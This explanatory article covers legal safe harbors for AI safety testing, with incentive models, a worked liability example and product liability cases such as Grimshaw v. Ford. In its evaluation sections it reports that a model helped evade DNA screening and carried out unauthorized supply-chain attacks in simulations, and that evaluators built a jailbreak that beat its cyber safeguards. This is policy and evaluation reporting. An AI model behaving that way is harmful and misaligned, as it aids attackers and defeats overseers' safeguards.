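# Legal safe harbors for voluntary AI safety testing and the incentives they create

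## What a safe harbor for safety testing is

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a party from liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions. In a safe harbor for safety testing, the main condition is that a company tests its own product for dangers. Some versions also require the company to report or fix what it finds. American lawmakers had long written such rules for polluters, lenders and holders of personal data. Since 2024, they have also proposed them for developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and enacted them in a few places. It is still disputed whether this protection would lead developers to look harder for real dangers or to run tests mainly for use in court.

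The argument for protection starts from a dilemma, which is that testing helps a developer fix faults but can also create evidence against it. Suppose a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it will help a user break into a hospital's computers. The developer can now repair the fault, but it has also created a dated record of what it knew. If the repair fails, or the developer releases the model without one, and a hospital later sues, that record may be the hospital's best evidence. The record would not exist if the developer had never run the test.

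Not testing also carries legal risk. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on responsibility for harm involving AI, discusses red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. A developer's failure to do it can count as evidence of carelessness, especially once the industry regards the practice as standard. Whether testing or not testing is riskier depends on how likely a lawsuit is, how serious a problem the tests find and how much a repair costs. A simple numerical model can show when one risk exceeds the other.

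There is some evidence that companies respond to the fear of creating a record. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, describes how, in insurance against cyberattacks, companies and insurers sometimes turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers to limit liability, and companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The study only predicts that AI developers will behave the same way, though the prediction is plausible.

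### How a test result enters a lawsuit

During document discovery in a US lawsuit, each side must give the other its relevant records. An AI developer may have to hand over test reports, risk assessments, logs and staff emails about them. Requests must be proportionate to the case, and a company may withhold privileged material, such as confidential requests for legal advice, but ordinary engineering tests are not privileged. *Operational Agency* compares the safety logs that AI systems generate with the internal safety documents that courts have long admitted as evidence in lawsuits over dangerous products.

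The record's value as evidence depends on the kind of claim. In a negligence claim, which concerns harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, the hospital would have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently and that the difference caused its loss. Courts judge care against the dangers that a company knew of or should have foreseen, so a report that describes the danger largely settles whether the developer could have foreseen it. The same report can help the developer, because finding a problem and fixing it promptly is about the best proof of care a company can offer.

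Strict liability applies whether or not the company took reasonable care. Under its pure form, a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not prove what anyone at the company knew. A test result still matters because it may show the defect. But a spotless testing record does not defeat the claim, so a safe harbor that only credits a developer with reasonable care does not protect it against such a claim.

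Test records do the most damage, and a company is most likely to benefit from ignorance, when a claimant asks for punitive damages. These go beyond compensation, and courts often award them when a defendant knew of a danger and ignored it. Many states require strong proof that the defendant consciously disregarded safety. A claimant can rarely prove this about a company that didn't know of the danger, but can prove it far more easily with a dated test report and the name of the manager who received it.

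### The forms of protection, from weakest to strongest

Legislators have several ways to soften the dilemma, and they differ in who must prove what.

The mildest form of safe harbor reduces the penalty. The company is still liable for the violation but pays less. To qualify, it generally has to show that it met certain conditions, such as finding the problem itself and reporting it in time. A lower fine from a regulator does not affect separate claims for damages, such as one from a hospital.

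An audit privilege is a right to keep the results of a self-examination out of court or away from regulators. To use it, a company must show that the document came from the kind of examination the privilege covers, and its opponent may argue that an exception applies. A hospital suing the company over a cyberattack, for example, can still win, but it has to build its case from other evidence, such as the traces the attack left on its machines.

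With a rebuttable presumption, the company proves one fact and the court assumes another until the other side brings enough evidence against it. A developer might prove that it followed a recognized testing standard, and the court would then presume that it took reasonable care. The value of this protection depends on which burden the presumption shifts. Under the federal rule of evidence, *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a presumption shifts only the burden of producing evidence. The burden of persuasion, meaning the risk of losing if the jury remains unconvinced, stays with the party that originally had it. The Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings* makes the same distinction for that state's courts.

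An ordinary presumption of reasonable care therefore adds little to the hospital's burden in a negligence suit, where it already has to produce evidence of carelessness and persuade the jury. To change many outcomes, a statute would have to go further, for instance by requiring unusually strong evidence to rebut the presumption.

An affirmative defense can defeat or reduce a claim even if the claimant proves the case. The hospital may prove carelessness, causation and loss and still recover nothing, which is a protection no presumption offers the developer. USLegal's *Civil Procedure Affirmative Defenses Law and Legal Definition* explains that the defendant must raise the defense in its answer to the complaint or lose it, and must then prove it, either as more likely than not or by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence. Gaps in the developer's testing record therefore count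 against the developer.

Immunity is freedom from liability or penalties for a violation, whether or not its details become public. The company typically has to show that it qualifies, perhaps by holding a certificate. Once it does, the hospital's evidence of carelessness makes no difference. Courts can often decide whether immunity applies before document discovery, in which case the test results may never leave the company. In practice, immunity can be hard to distinguish from an affirmative defense, because a defendant often has to plead it as one.

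The ranking is approximate, because a privilege over the only document that reveals the danger could protect a company more than a presumption rebuttable by a single expert witness.

Stronger protection also makes a badly chosen condition more harmful. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent inspection of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. They warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. They think a shield is most justified when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way the developer could not plausibly have prevented even with best practices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* objects on similar grounds to blanket immunity in exchange for certification, and regards such immunity as a crude substitute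 for liability insurance.

The safe harbors discussed here protect developers, but the term has another use in AI policy. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors for outside researchers and auditors, who fear that a developer will sue them or suspend their accounts if they probe its models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also favors safe harbors for third-party evaluators. This kind of protection makes unwelcome findings more likely and does not shield the developer from claims by injured people.

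### The events that earn protection

A legislature that has settled on a form of protection must still decide what triggers it. There are five candidates, which a statute can combine:

- running a test;
- passing a test;
- finding a flaw;
- reporting the flaw, to a regulator or to the public;
- fixing the flaw.

The event that triggers protection affects what a company has reason to do. If running a test is enough, a company can run the cheapest one. If it has to pass, it has a reason to choose a test it expects to pass and avoid tests it might fail. Protecting companies that find flaws removes that incentive, and a Texas AI statute protects companies that discover their own violations through testing. But finding a flaw does not by itself make anyone safer. Reporting puts the finding before someone with no stake in the product. Fixing the flaw is the only one of these events that removes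 the danger, but it is also the hardest to verify from outside. The following sections use these events to compare the older regimes with the AI laws and bills.

### What a pre-deployment evaluation looks like

The testing in question is mostly pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or behavior before its release. For example, SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on November 17, 2026, and published a summary and a full technical report. SecureBio worked on a tight schedule. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it got access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions of the model on November 6 and handed in its final report on November 13.

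OpenAI supplied several versions of the same model. One had the full safeguards planned for the public product. Another lacked the separate filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous biology requests, so that SecureBio could see whether the model itself would refuse. A third, which OpenAI did not release, had no biological safeguards of either kind and showed what the model could do when it did not refuse.

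The version without classifiers scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. Its score was only about three points higher than that of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The more important result was that the new model refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the screening DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, even without classifiers. In some cases the new model swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and went on helping, but SecureBio judged that a user could still apply the advice to a harmful sequence.

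SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which sent an updated version that refused 100% of the requests with the classifiers still off. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request. The fix still mattered because users may find ways around the classifiers, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers.

In a lawsuit over this weakness, the plaintiff could use the preliminary findings to show that OpenAI knew of it 18 days before release, and OpenAI could use the later results to show that it acted. If OpenAI had released the early version unchanged, only the preliminary findings would exist.

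### Telling a search for risks from a test made for court

A safe harbor may lead developers to look for serious dangers and remove them. It may instead lead them to practice what scholars of regulation call symbolic compliance, adopting policies and procedures that look like compliance but change little in practice. Both produce many test reports, so the volume of testing is weak evidence of which is happening. Four other signs are more useful, though none is conclusive.

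One is the seriousness of the flaws the tests find. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model carried out unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. A company that commissioned tests only to impress a jury would not want that result. A report of no flaws is harder to interpret, because it could come from a safe model or a weak test. It becomes suspicious when other testers find serious flaws in the same model.

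Repairs are a second sign, provided that somebody checks them. SecureBio was able to rerun its test on the updated GPT-6.2 Astra. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI researchers spent six hours developing a jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5. The jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards, worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, evidently in response, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. A statute that rewards repairs therefore has to say who determines whether they worked.

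Who chooses the tests and the testers also matters. SecureBio kept control of its own methods, while OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full abilities. Such independence depends on the developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Developers can also refuse access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic did not let AISI test its Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic did let METR, an outside evaluator, assess how far the next version, Mythos 5.2, could automate AI research. METR (2026) did that work without pay, which removes one reason to please the client, but Anthropic still chose the evaluator.

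The last sign is whether the company shares its results with anyone outside it. When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which is a technical report on the model's abilities, its safeguards and the tests behind the release decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on the day of the model's release and covers biological, chemical and cyber abilities, among others. How much detail a developer publishes matters more than whether it publishes at all. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that published evaluation results allow third parties to scrutinize the methods, and so to notice a test that was too easy.

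Even an outside evaluator may not be free to publish everything. METR drafted the summary of its Mythos 5.2 evaluation, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that fact. Anthropic said the details could help competing developers, a reason unrelated to lawsuits. Secrecy alone is therefore weak evidence that a company is testing to protect itself in court. It is stronger evidence if the company also chose the test and nobody can confirm that problems were fixed.

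## When a company gains by looking for risks

Economists have studied the choice between testing and staying ignorant since the early 1990s, mostly for factories and consumer products. They usually assume that a company cares only about money. Such a company gains by looking for a danger if the expected liability it avoids exceeds the cost of the test, the repairs and any extra legal trouble the finding brings. Expected liability is the size of the liability multiplied by its probability.

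### When liability alone is enough

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, considered a simple case in which a company does not know whether its activity is dangerous. The company can pay a fixed price to find out, for example through laboratory tests, and then choose its precautions accordingly. In this case, testing does not make a lawsuit more likely.

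Under strict liability, this company runs the tests that are worth running and takes the right precautions, even without a safe harbor. It pays for the tests, the precautions and any remaining harm, so the cheapest choice for the company is also the cheapest for society. For example, it will pay $1 million for a test that should save $5 million in harm and precautions, but not for one that should save only $500,000.

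Under negligence, whether a company gains by looking for risks depends on how courts set the standard of care, as Goeschl and Pfrommer (2015) explain in *Learning by Negligence*. If a court asks which precautions were right given what the company knew, ignorance lowers the standard and the company has too little reason to learn. Under a better standard, the court asks which precautions would have been right for a company that had done all the testing worth doing. A company that skipped a worthwhile test is then liable for not taking the precautions the test would have shown were needed.

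Courts could also judge a company's precautions against the true danger, whether or not the company could have known it. Shavell found that this rule also fails. It may even cause too much testing, according to a 1992 article by Louis Kaplow and Shavell, summarized in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014). A company that meets the standard of care escapes all liability, even for harm its precautions did not prevent. Information that helps it meet the standard is therefore worth more to the company than to the public.

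### When the test produces the evidence

Shavell's assumption about lawsuits did not hold for the Coors Brewing Company. In a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, Coors found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapor. When the company disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would otherwise never have known about. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to introduce a model in which investigating makes punishment more likely.

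In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a firm cannot fix a harm until it has investigated. An investigation always reveals the harm, and the firm then either fixes it completely or leaves it alone. A regulator may detect an unfixed harm even if the firm never investigated, but is more likely to if it did, because investigations leave documents behind and sometimes prompt employees to talk. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that firms therefore investigate too little under both strict liability and negligence.

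Suppose a firm causes a harm of 10, and the regulator detects it half the time if the firm has investigated and a quarter of the time if it has not. The fine must be 20 for the expected fine after an investigation to equal the harm, which is necessary for the firm to make the right decision about repairs. But a firm that hasn't investigated then expects to pay only 5. If the repair costs 6, investigating and fixing the problem would save society 4, before counting the cost of the investigation. The firm would lose 1, because it would spend 6 to avoid an expected fine of 5.

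Harms that cost too much to fix discourage investigation even more. If the repair costs 12, the firm will rightly leave the harm alone, so investigating only doubles its expected fine from 5 to 10. A negligence rule imposes no penalty for leaving such a harm unfixed, so it removes this second problem but not the first.

In principle, the solution is to impose higher fines on firms that did not investigate. If the fine is 40 for firms that did not investigate and 20 for those that did, each expects to pay 10, so investigating no longer raises a firm's expected fine. Unlike most safe harbors, this arrangement does not require an investigating firm to report or fix anything. The firm still has enough reason to make any worthwhile repair because its expected fine equals the harm.

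But a regulator can rarely observe how hard a firm looked for risks. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three substitutes, the first of which is how the regulator detected the violation. In their example, the regulator catches 30% of violations at firms that investigated, and finds a revealing document in 70% of those cases. At firms that did not investigate, it catches 15% and finds a document in 20% of those cases. It then fines the firm eight times the harm if there is no document and much less if there is one. The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but it must be four-thirds for both kinds of firm to expect to pay exactly the harm they cause. An incriminating internal report would thus reduce the fine, whereas it usually increases punitive damages.

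Another of their proposals, which they call inverse negligence, adds a penalty for harms from problems the firm would have fixed if it had known about them. This punishes ignorance directly, but the regulator has to know roughly what repairs cost. The remaining proposal lowers the fine for firms that report what they find. A report shows that the firm investigated, since a firm that never looked has nothing to report.

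### Rewards for reporting and repair

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) made an earlier case for rewarding reports in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, which studied people and companies that already know what they have done. Suppose the fine for a violation is 10 and the regulator catches 30% of violators. A violator who stays silent expects to pay 3. If the regulator offers a certain fine of slightly less than 3 to anyone who reports, violators will report, and breaking the rule remains about as unattractive as before. The regulator saves the cost of catching them, and violators who dislike risk benefit from the certainty. The discount only has to be large enough to make reporting the better choice. Forgiving the violation entirely would weaken the reason to obey the rule.

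Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, extended the analysis to violations that can be cleaned up afterward. Companies that do not report will pay for a costly clean-up only when the regulator catches them, so at a detection rate of 30% most of the damage remains. If companies report and clean up, every violation gets the benefit of a clean-up. The argument also applies to a flaw in an AI model that runs on the developer's own servers, where a repair protects every user from then on. It is weaker for a model that people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot make them install the repaired version.

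For AI testing, the main gap in both arguments is that developers often do not know about a flaw until they look for it. A discount for reporting can still encourage them to look, as Pfaff and Sanchirico show, but only if the reports are honest. They warn that firms may disclose milder violations to draw attention away from serious ones, and that a firm that never investigated might invent a moderate problem for the same purpose. They also doubt that reporting saves as much enforcement money as its supporters expect, because the regulator must keep inspectors ready and continue inspecting the firms that never looked.

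### A worked example

The following example combines these effects. Suppose a developer sells an AI coding assistant that may have a flaw exposing customers' passwords. All amounts are invented and in millions of dollars.

In this example, a company's product has a flaw with probability 0.2. If the flaw exists, it has already hurt some customers, and finding it creates a record that adds 4 to the company's liability for that harm. If left unfixed, it will cause a further 50 in harm, which the injured customers will recover with probability 0.3, so the company expects to pay 15 for leaving it in place. Fixing it costs 8. The company can choose between a deep test, which costs 1 and finds the flaw 90% of the time, and a shallow test, which costs 0.2 and finds it 10% of the time.

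With no safe harbor, a flaw that the company finds costs it 12 (8 for the repair and 4 for the record), and a flaw that it misses costs 15. Its expected costs are:

- no test: 0.2 × 15 = 3
- shallow test: 0.2 + 0.2 × (0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 15) = 3.14
- deep test: 1 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 15) = 3.46

The company does not test, and expected future harm is 0.2 × 50 = 10. The deep test would be better for society because the total cost would be 3.44: 1 for the test, an average of 1.44 for repairs, and 1 in remaining expected harm.

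Now suppose a legislature gives a full defense to any company that completes a test. The company no longer pays damages, only the costs of testing and repairs. These come to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.36 for the shallow test and 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 8 = 2.44 for the deep one. The company chooses the shallow test, which misses nine flaws in ten, and expected harm falls only from 10 to 9.

Even that small improvement depends on the company fixing the flaws it finds, and the full defense removes its legal reason to fix them. A company that cared only about liability would pay 0.2 for the shallow test and leave any flaw in place, and expected harm would return to 10. Guerrero and Innes found a comparable effect in American states, where sweeping immunity for self-audits raised toxic pollution. A legislature can try to prevent this by requiring a test of a certain quality, but then someone has to judge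 the quality. California's proposed defense for certified AI models gave that job to the certifiers.

Suppose instead that the legislature waives only the added 4, and only for flaws that the company finds, reports and fixes. The cost to the company is then 8 for a flaw it finds and still 15 for one it misses. The deep test costs 1 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 15) = 2.74, the shallow test costs 3.06 and not testing still costs 3. The company runs the deep test, and expected harm falls to 1.

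| Rule | No test | Shallow test | Deep test | Company's choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | 3 | 3.14 | 3.46 | No test | 10 |
| Full defense for any completed test | 3 | 0.36 | 2.44 | Shallow test | 9 |
| Added 4 waived for flaws found, reported and fixed | 3 | 3.06 | 2.74 | Deep test | 1 |
| The same waiver, with recovery at 0.1 | 1 | 1.26 | 2.54 | No test | 10 |

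The narrower protection does better because its value depends on how many flaws the company finds. The waiver is worth 0.72 on average to a company that runs the deep test and only 0.08 to one that runs the shallow test. No official has to decide whether the test was deep enough, although someone still has to confirm that each flaw was real and its repair worked. The company remains liable for flaws it misses, which gives it another reason to test thoroughly.

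### The threat behind the offer

The last row of the table changes only the chance that injured customers recover damages, from 0.3 to 0.1. Not testing now costs the company 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 = 1. With the waiver, the deep test costs 1 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5) = 2.54, so the company stops testing and expected harm goes back to 10.

A more generous waiver would not restore the company's incentive to run the deep test and make the repairs. They cost 2.44 on average before the company pays any damages, while doing nothing exposes it to a liability of only 1. A safe harbor can only relieve a company of liability, so it works only if the company would face a real threat of liability without it.

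With these numbers, the company tests deeply without any safe harbor once the chance of recovery exceeds about 35%. Below about 27%, it does not test even with the waiver. The waiver changes the company's behavior only in the narrow range between those two figures. Other invented numbers would move or widen that range, and nobody knows where a real AI developer would fall. A legislature that wants more testing could also make it easier for injured people to recover damages. If it offers a safe harbor but also makes lawsuits harder to win, the second change may cancel the first. Where the penalties are fines, enforcement by regulators can likewise encourage testing, as experience with the US environmental agency's audit policy suggests.

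This also helps reconcile the example with Shavell's result. If injured customers always recovered in full, the company would already be paying for all past harm, so the record would add nothing to its liability for that harm. Not testing would cost the company 10 and the deep test would cost it 3.44, the same as they cost society. The fear of creating a record matters most when injured people often fail to recover without one.

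### What the example leaves out

The company in the example considers only its legal bills, repair costs and testing costs, while real developers also have reputations to protect. If future harm from the flaw would lose the company more than about 2.6 in business, the deep test is worth its cost even without a safe harbor. But a published finding can also lose customers, and when it does, a rule that requires disclosure makes testing less attractive.

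Competition to release first discourages testing. In the example, with the waiver, the deep test costs only 0.26, or $260,000, less than not testing. If the test delays a new version and the company loses more than that in sales, it will skip the test. A large AI developer could take in $260,000 in less than an hour, so a safe harbor may do little to encourage tests that delay a release.

Employees' aims may also differ from the company's, although Pfaff and Sanchirico treat the firm as a unit. Many engineers and safety researchers want to know what a model can do whatever the lawyers advise, and they may run tests that the company would decide against if it considered only its own interests. They may also report a flaw to a regulator or a journalist if managers don't fix it. That possibility makes managers more likely to fix flaws, but it may also make them warier of commissioning tests.

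Insurance can weaken the incentive to learn about risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle analyzed companies that dislike risk and can buy insurance at a fair price, and found that some may prefer ignorance even when information is free. In the example, an untested company could insure against its liability for future harm for a premium of 3 million. A free and perfect test would lower its average cost to 1.6 million, but the company would face a one-in-five chance of an 8 million repair bill and otherwise no cost. A cautious enough company may prefer the certain cost of 3 million. Some incentive to learn remains because insurers commonly renew policies each year and can raise the premium after a claim.

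Some dangers do not show up in any test before release. Goeschl and Pfrommer cite a study claiming that more than half of the drugs approved in the United States later showed serious side effects that the trials had missed. They argue that when society can learn about a risk only through use, a well-designed negligence rule can sometimes do better than strict liability, which may deter the early use that would reveal the danger. The argument is less attractive when the first sign of a danger could be a disaster.

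Very large harms create the most serious problem, because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose the flaw would cause $50 billion in harm instead of $50 million, and the company could pay only $50 million. All of the company's figures would stay the same, but the expected harm from an untested product would rise to $10 billion. With a recovery rate of 0.1, the company would still refuse to spend about $2.5 million on the deep test and repairs, even with the waiver. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell identifies two weaknesses of liability: injured people may not sue, and the company may be unable to pay in full. Safety regulation is also flawed, because regulators often know too little about the risks. Shavell concludes that society generally does better with both liability and regulation than with either alone. For the largest AI risks, this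 suggests requiring some tests and using liability to encourage companies to look further than the rules require.

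## How product liability law treats companies that test

Product liability law decides when manufacturers must compensate people injured by their products. American courts have generally offered manufacturers no safe harbor for testing. They treat testing as a duty manufacturers owe their customers, and they let injured customers see the results. The main exceptions involve medical devices and, for almost three decades in Michigan, prescription drugs. Manufacturers had to satisfy a federal regulator to qualify.

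### The duty to test

A claimant usually has to prove a flaw in manufacture, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. In design and warning cases, most American courts ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the danger, so these claims resemble negligence even where courts call them strict liability. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a leading asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, even if they knew less, and required them to test as thoroughly as the danger warrants. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, similarly makes sellers responsible for knowing whatever reasonable testing before sale would have revealed.

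Suppose a reasonable evaluation would have shown that an AI model helps users break into a hospital's computers. A developer that never ran the evaluation should have known of the danger, and a court applying these rules would judge the model's design and warnings as if the developer had known. This is close to the better of the negligence standards in Shavell's theory, under which skipping a worthwhile test does not lower the standard of care.

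Common practice does not settle how much testing is reasonable. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a court found a breach of duty because a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, therefore already carry weight in negligence cases. A claimant could cite the framework against a developer that ignored it, and a developer that followed it could cite it in its defense. That developer would still lose if the court thought the whole industry tested too little.

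Manufacturers have a stronger defense when nobody could have found the danger with the best scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defense. New Jersey's supreme court rejected it in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), an asbestos case, but two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, largely limited that ruling to the facts of that case. After *Feldman*, a manufacturer could avoid liability for failing to warn of a danger if it proved that knowledge of the danger was unavailable. A thorough search that found nothing is much better evidence for this defense than a cursory test.

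Manufacturers can also cite compliance with safety regulations as evidence that a product was safe. Under the *Restatement*, a jury may still find a compliant product defective, because regulations often set only a minimum and some are out of date. A product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses. In a few states, including Texas and Tennessee, compliance creates a rebuttable presumption in the manufacturer's favor.

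### When ignorance still pays

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that liability can reward manufacturers for not testing. A person with cancer who sues a chemical company has to prove that the chemical can cause that kind of cancer, and courts expect scientific studies as proof. Often only the manufacturer is well placed to do these studies. If it doesn't do them, the claim may fail for lack of evidence even if the chemical is dangerous, whereas a manufacturer that tests and finds a danger has paid for evidence that claimants can use against it.

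The state of chemical testing at the time was consistent with this argument. In 1998, the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that 43% of the chemicals produced or imported in the largest volumes had no publicly available basic toxicity data, and only 7% had a full set. But federal regulators had also required few tests, so these figures do not show how much of the gap was due to liability.

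A duty to test may not remove the reward for skipping tests, because the claimant must still prove what the tests would have shown, which may take the very studies the manufacturer never did. This weakens the usual reply to Wagner, that a manufacturer gains nothing by skipping tests if the law holds it responsible for whatever reasonable tests would have shown. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a breast implant case, a California appeals court refused to recognize a separate claim for failure to test, partly because the link to the injury would depend on the unknown outcome of a test nobody had run.

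Wagner therefore proposed shifting the burden of proof to the manufacturer if it had not done basic tests and the claimant had fallen seriously ill after substantial exposure. The court would presume that the product caused the illness unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. Like the higher fines for firms that did not investigate in Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, this would increase what a manufacturer could expect to pay if it did not test.

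How far Wagner's argument applies to AI probably depends on the kind of harm. After a cyberattack, an expert could run the missing test on a saved copy of the model within days, if the developer kept a copy and the court ordered access. Slower harms, such as a chatbot's effect on its users' mental health, are more like the chemical cases because they have many possible causes and take long studies to establish.

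### Crash tests as evidence against Ford

The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) is the best-known example of a manufacturer's own tests counting against it. In May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway, and another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The impact punctured the fuel tank, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns.

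Ford had crash-tested the design during development, partly to see whether it would meet a proposed federal standard. In rear impacts at 21 miles per hour, the tank broke open and leaked. Modified cars with a rubber bladder inside the tank, a stiffer rear structure or the tank above the rear axle passed Ford's tests at speeds where the standard design failed.

Individual changes would have cost between $1.80 and $9.95 per car, and a $15.30 package would have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car the size of the one that hit the Pinto. Former Ford engineers testified that the test results had gone up the chain of command. In April 1971, managers at a product review meeting discussed a report on the savings from delaying the repairs.

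The failed tests helped the claimants prove that Ford's managers knew of the danger, and the successful ones showed that the managers could have removed it for a few dollars. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that amount. The court held that selling the car with knowledge of such test results amounted to malice, which California law required for punitive damages.

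Ford had to pay punitive damages because it sold the Pinto without fixing the defects its tests had found. If Ford had spent the $15.30 to fix the car, the same tests would have been evidence of its care. According to the court, engineers in the industry were expected to redesign and retest a prototype that failed. Without the tests, punitive damages would have been much harder to win. But Ford would probably have saved little on compensation, because the claimants also relied on strict liability and Ford did not dispute the amount on appeal.

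The case is more worrying for a company that finds a danger it cannot fully remove. AI developers often release models knowing that some users will get around the safeguards. Ford argued that almost any design decision could look malicious under the jury instructions, because a safer alternative nearly always exists. The appeals court agreed that malice required conscious disregard of probable injury, not merely possible injury, but found that the error in the instructions had not affected the verdict. A developer with a report of a remote danger is therefore in a much better position than Ford was. The court refused to require clear and convincing evidence of malice, but California's legislature raised the standard of proof to that level in 1987.

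The size of the award also matters for deterrence. At $15.30 per car, the reduced award of $3.5 million would have paid for repairs to about 229,000 cars, and Ford built more than 3 million Pintos. The original $125 million would have covered about 8 million. The reduced award alone would not have justified the repairs to a company that considered only costs, so the threat came from the prospect of many such lawsuits and the damage to Ford's reputation.

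### Why the rule on later repairs does not cover earlier tests

US evidence law does protect one kind of safety work. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a product defect. The rule also covers safety devices, new warnings and changes in company policy. Its main purpose is to avoid discouraging safety improvements. The idea predates the 1975 federal rules. The law firm Goldberg Segalla (2021) quotes an 1890 Indiana decision in which the court worried that people would put off repairs if judges treated them as confessions.

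A court may still admit evidence of the repair for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.

The rule does not protect a developer's earlier test results, partly because of timing. The committee that drafts the federal rules explained in 1997 that the exclusion applies only to measures taken after the injury behind the lawsuit. Suppose a developer releases a model in March, strengthens its safeguards in May and is sued over an April attack. The rule would bar the plaintiff from using the new safeguards to prove a defect. If the attack instead came in June, through an older copy without the new safeguards, the rule would not apply. It would not exclude a February test report in either case.

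The rule also covers measures that would have made the injury less likely, and a test does not do that until somebody acts on the results. Most courts therefore do not apply the rule even to investigations after an accident, according to *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, a chapter of a legal treatise. Massachusetts is an exception. The Commonwealth cites a 1988 case in which its highest court excluded the results of a defendant's inquiry into an accident's causes.

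Judges have long disagreed about whether companies need this kind of protection. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's supreme court refused to apply the state's version of the rule to strict liability claims. The court thought a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous and risk many more lawsuits just to keep evidence of one improvement from a jury. The federal rule-makers took the opposite side in 1997, when they extended Rule 407 to claims about defective products.

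### The attempt to keep safety reviews out of court

A company that wants to protect its test results needs something like an audit privilege. For a time, some American judges seemed ready to create a broad one, called the privilege of self-critical analysis. It began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), in the District of Columbia district court. The administrator of a patient's estate had asked for the minutes of meetings at which the hospital's doctors reviewed their work. The judge refused, reasoning that doctors would not criticize each other honestly if a colleague's patient could later use their words in a malpractice suit. A claimant could still overcome the privilege by showing exceptional need.

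The idea caught on in medicine. By 1995, most states had passed statutes that protected doctors' reviews of one another's patient care, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1995). Companies in other industries argued that their internal reviews deserved the same protection.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument for ordinary safety reviews in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). Kevin Dowling, first mate on a cruise ship, injured his back when he slipped on the deck. He blamed oil leaking from mooring equipment and asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The company produced heavily edited extracts from four meetings, and a trial judge allowed it to withhold the rest. After Dowling lost at trial, the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial and told the company to hand over the minutes.

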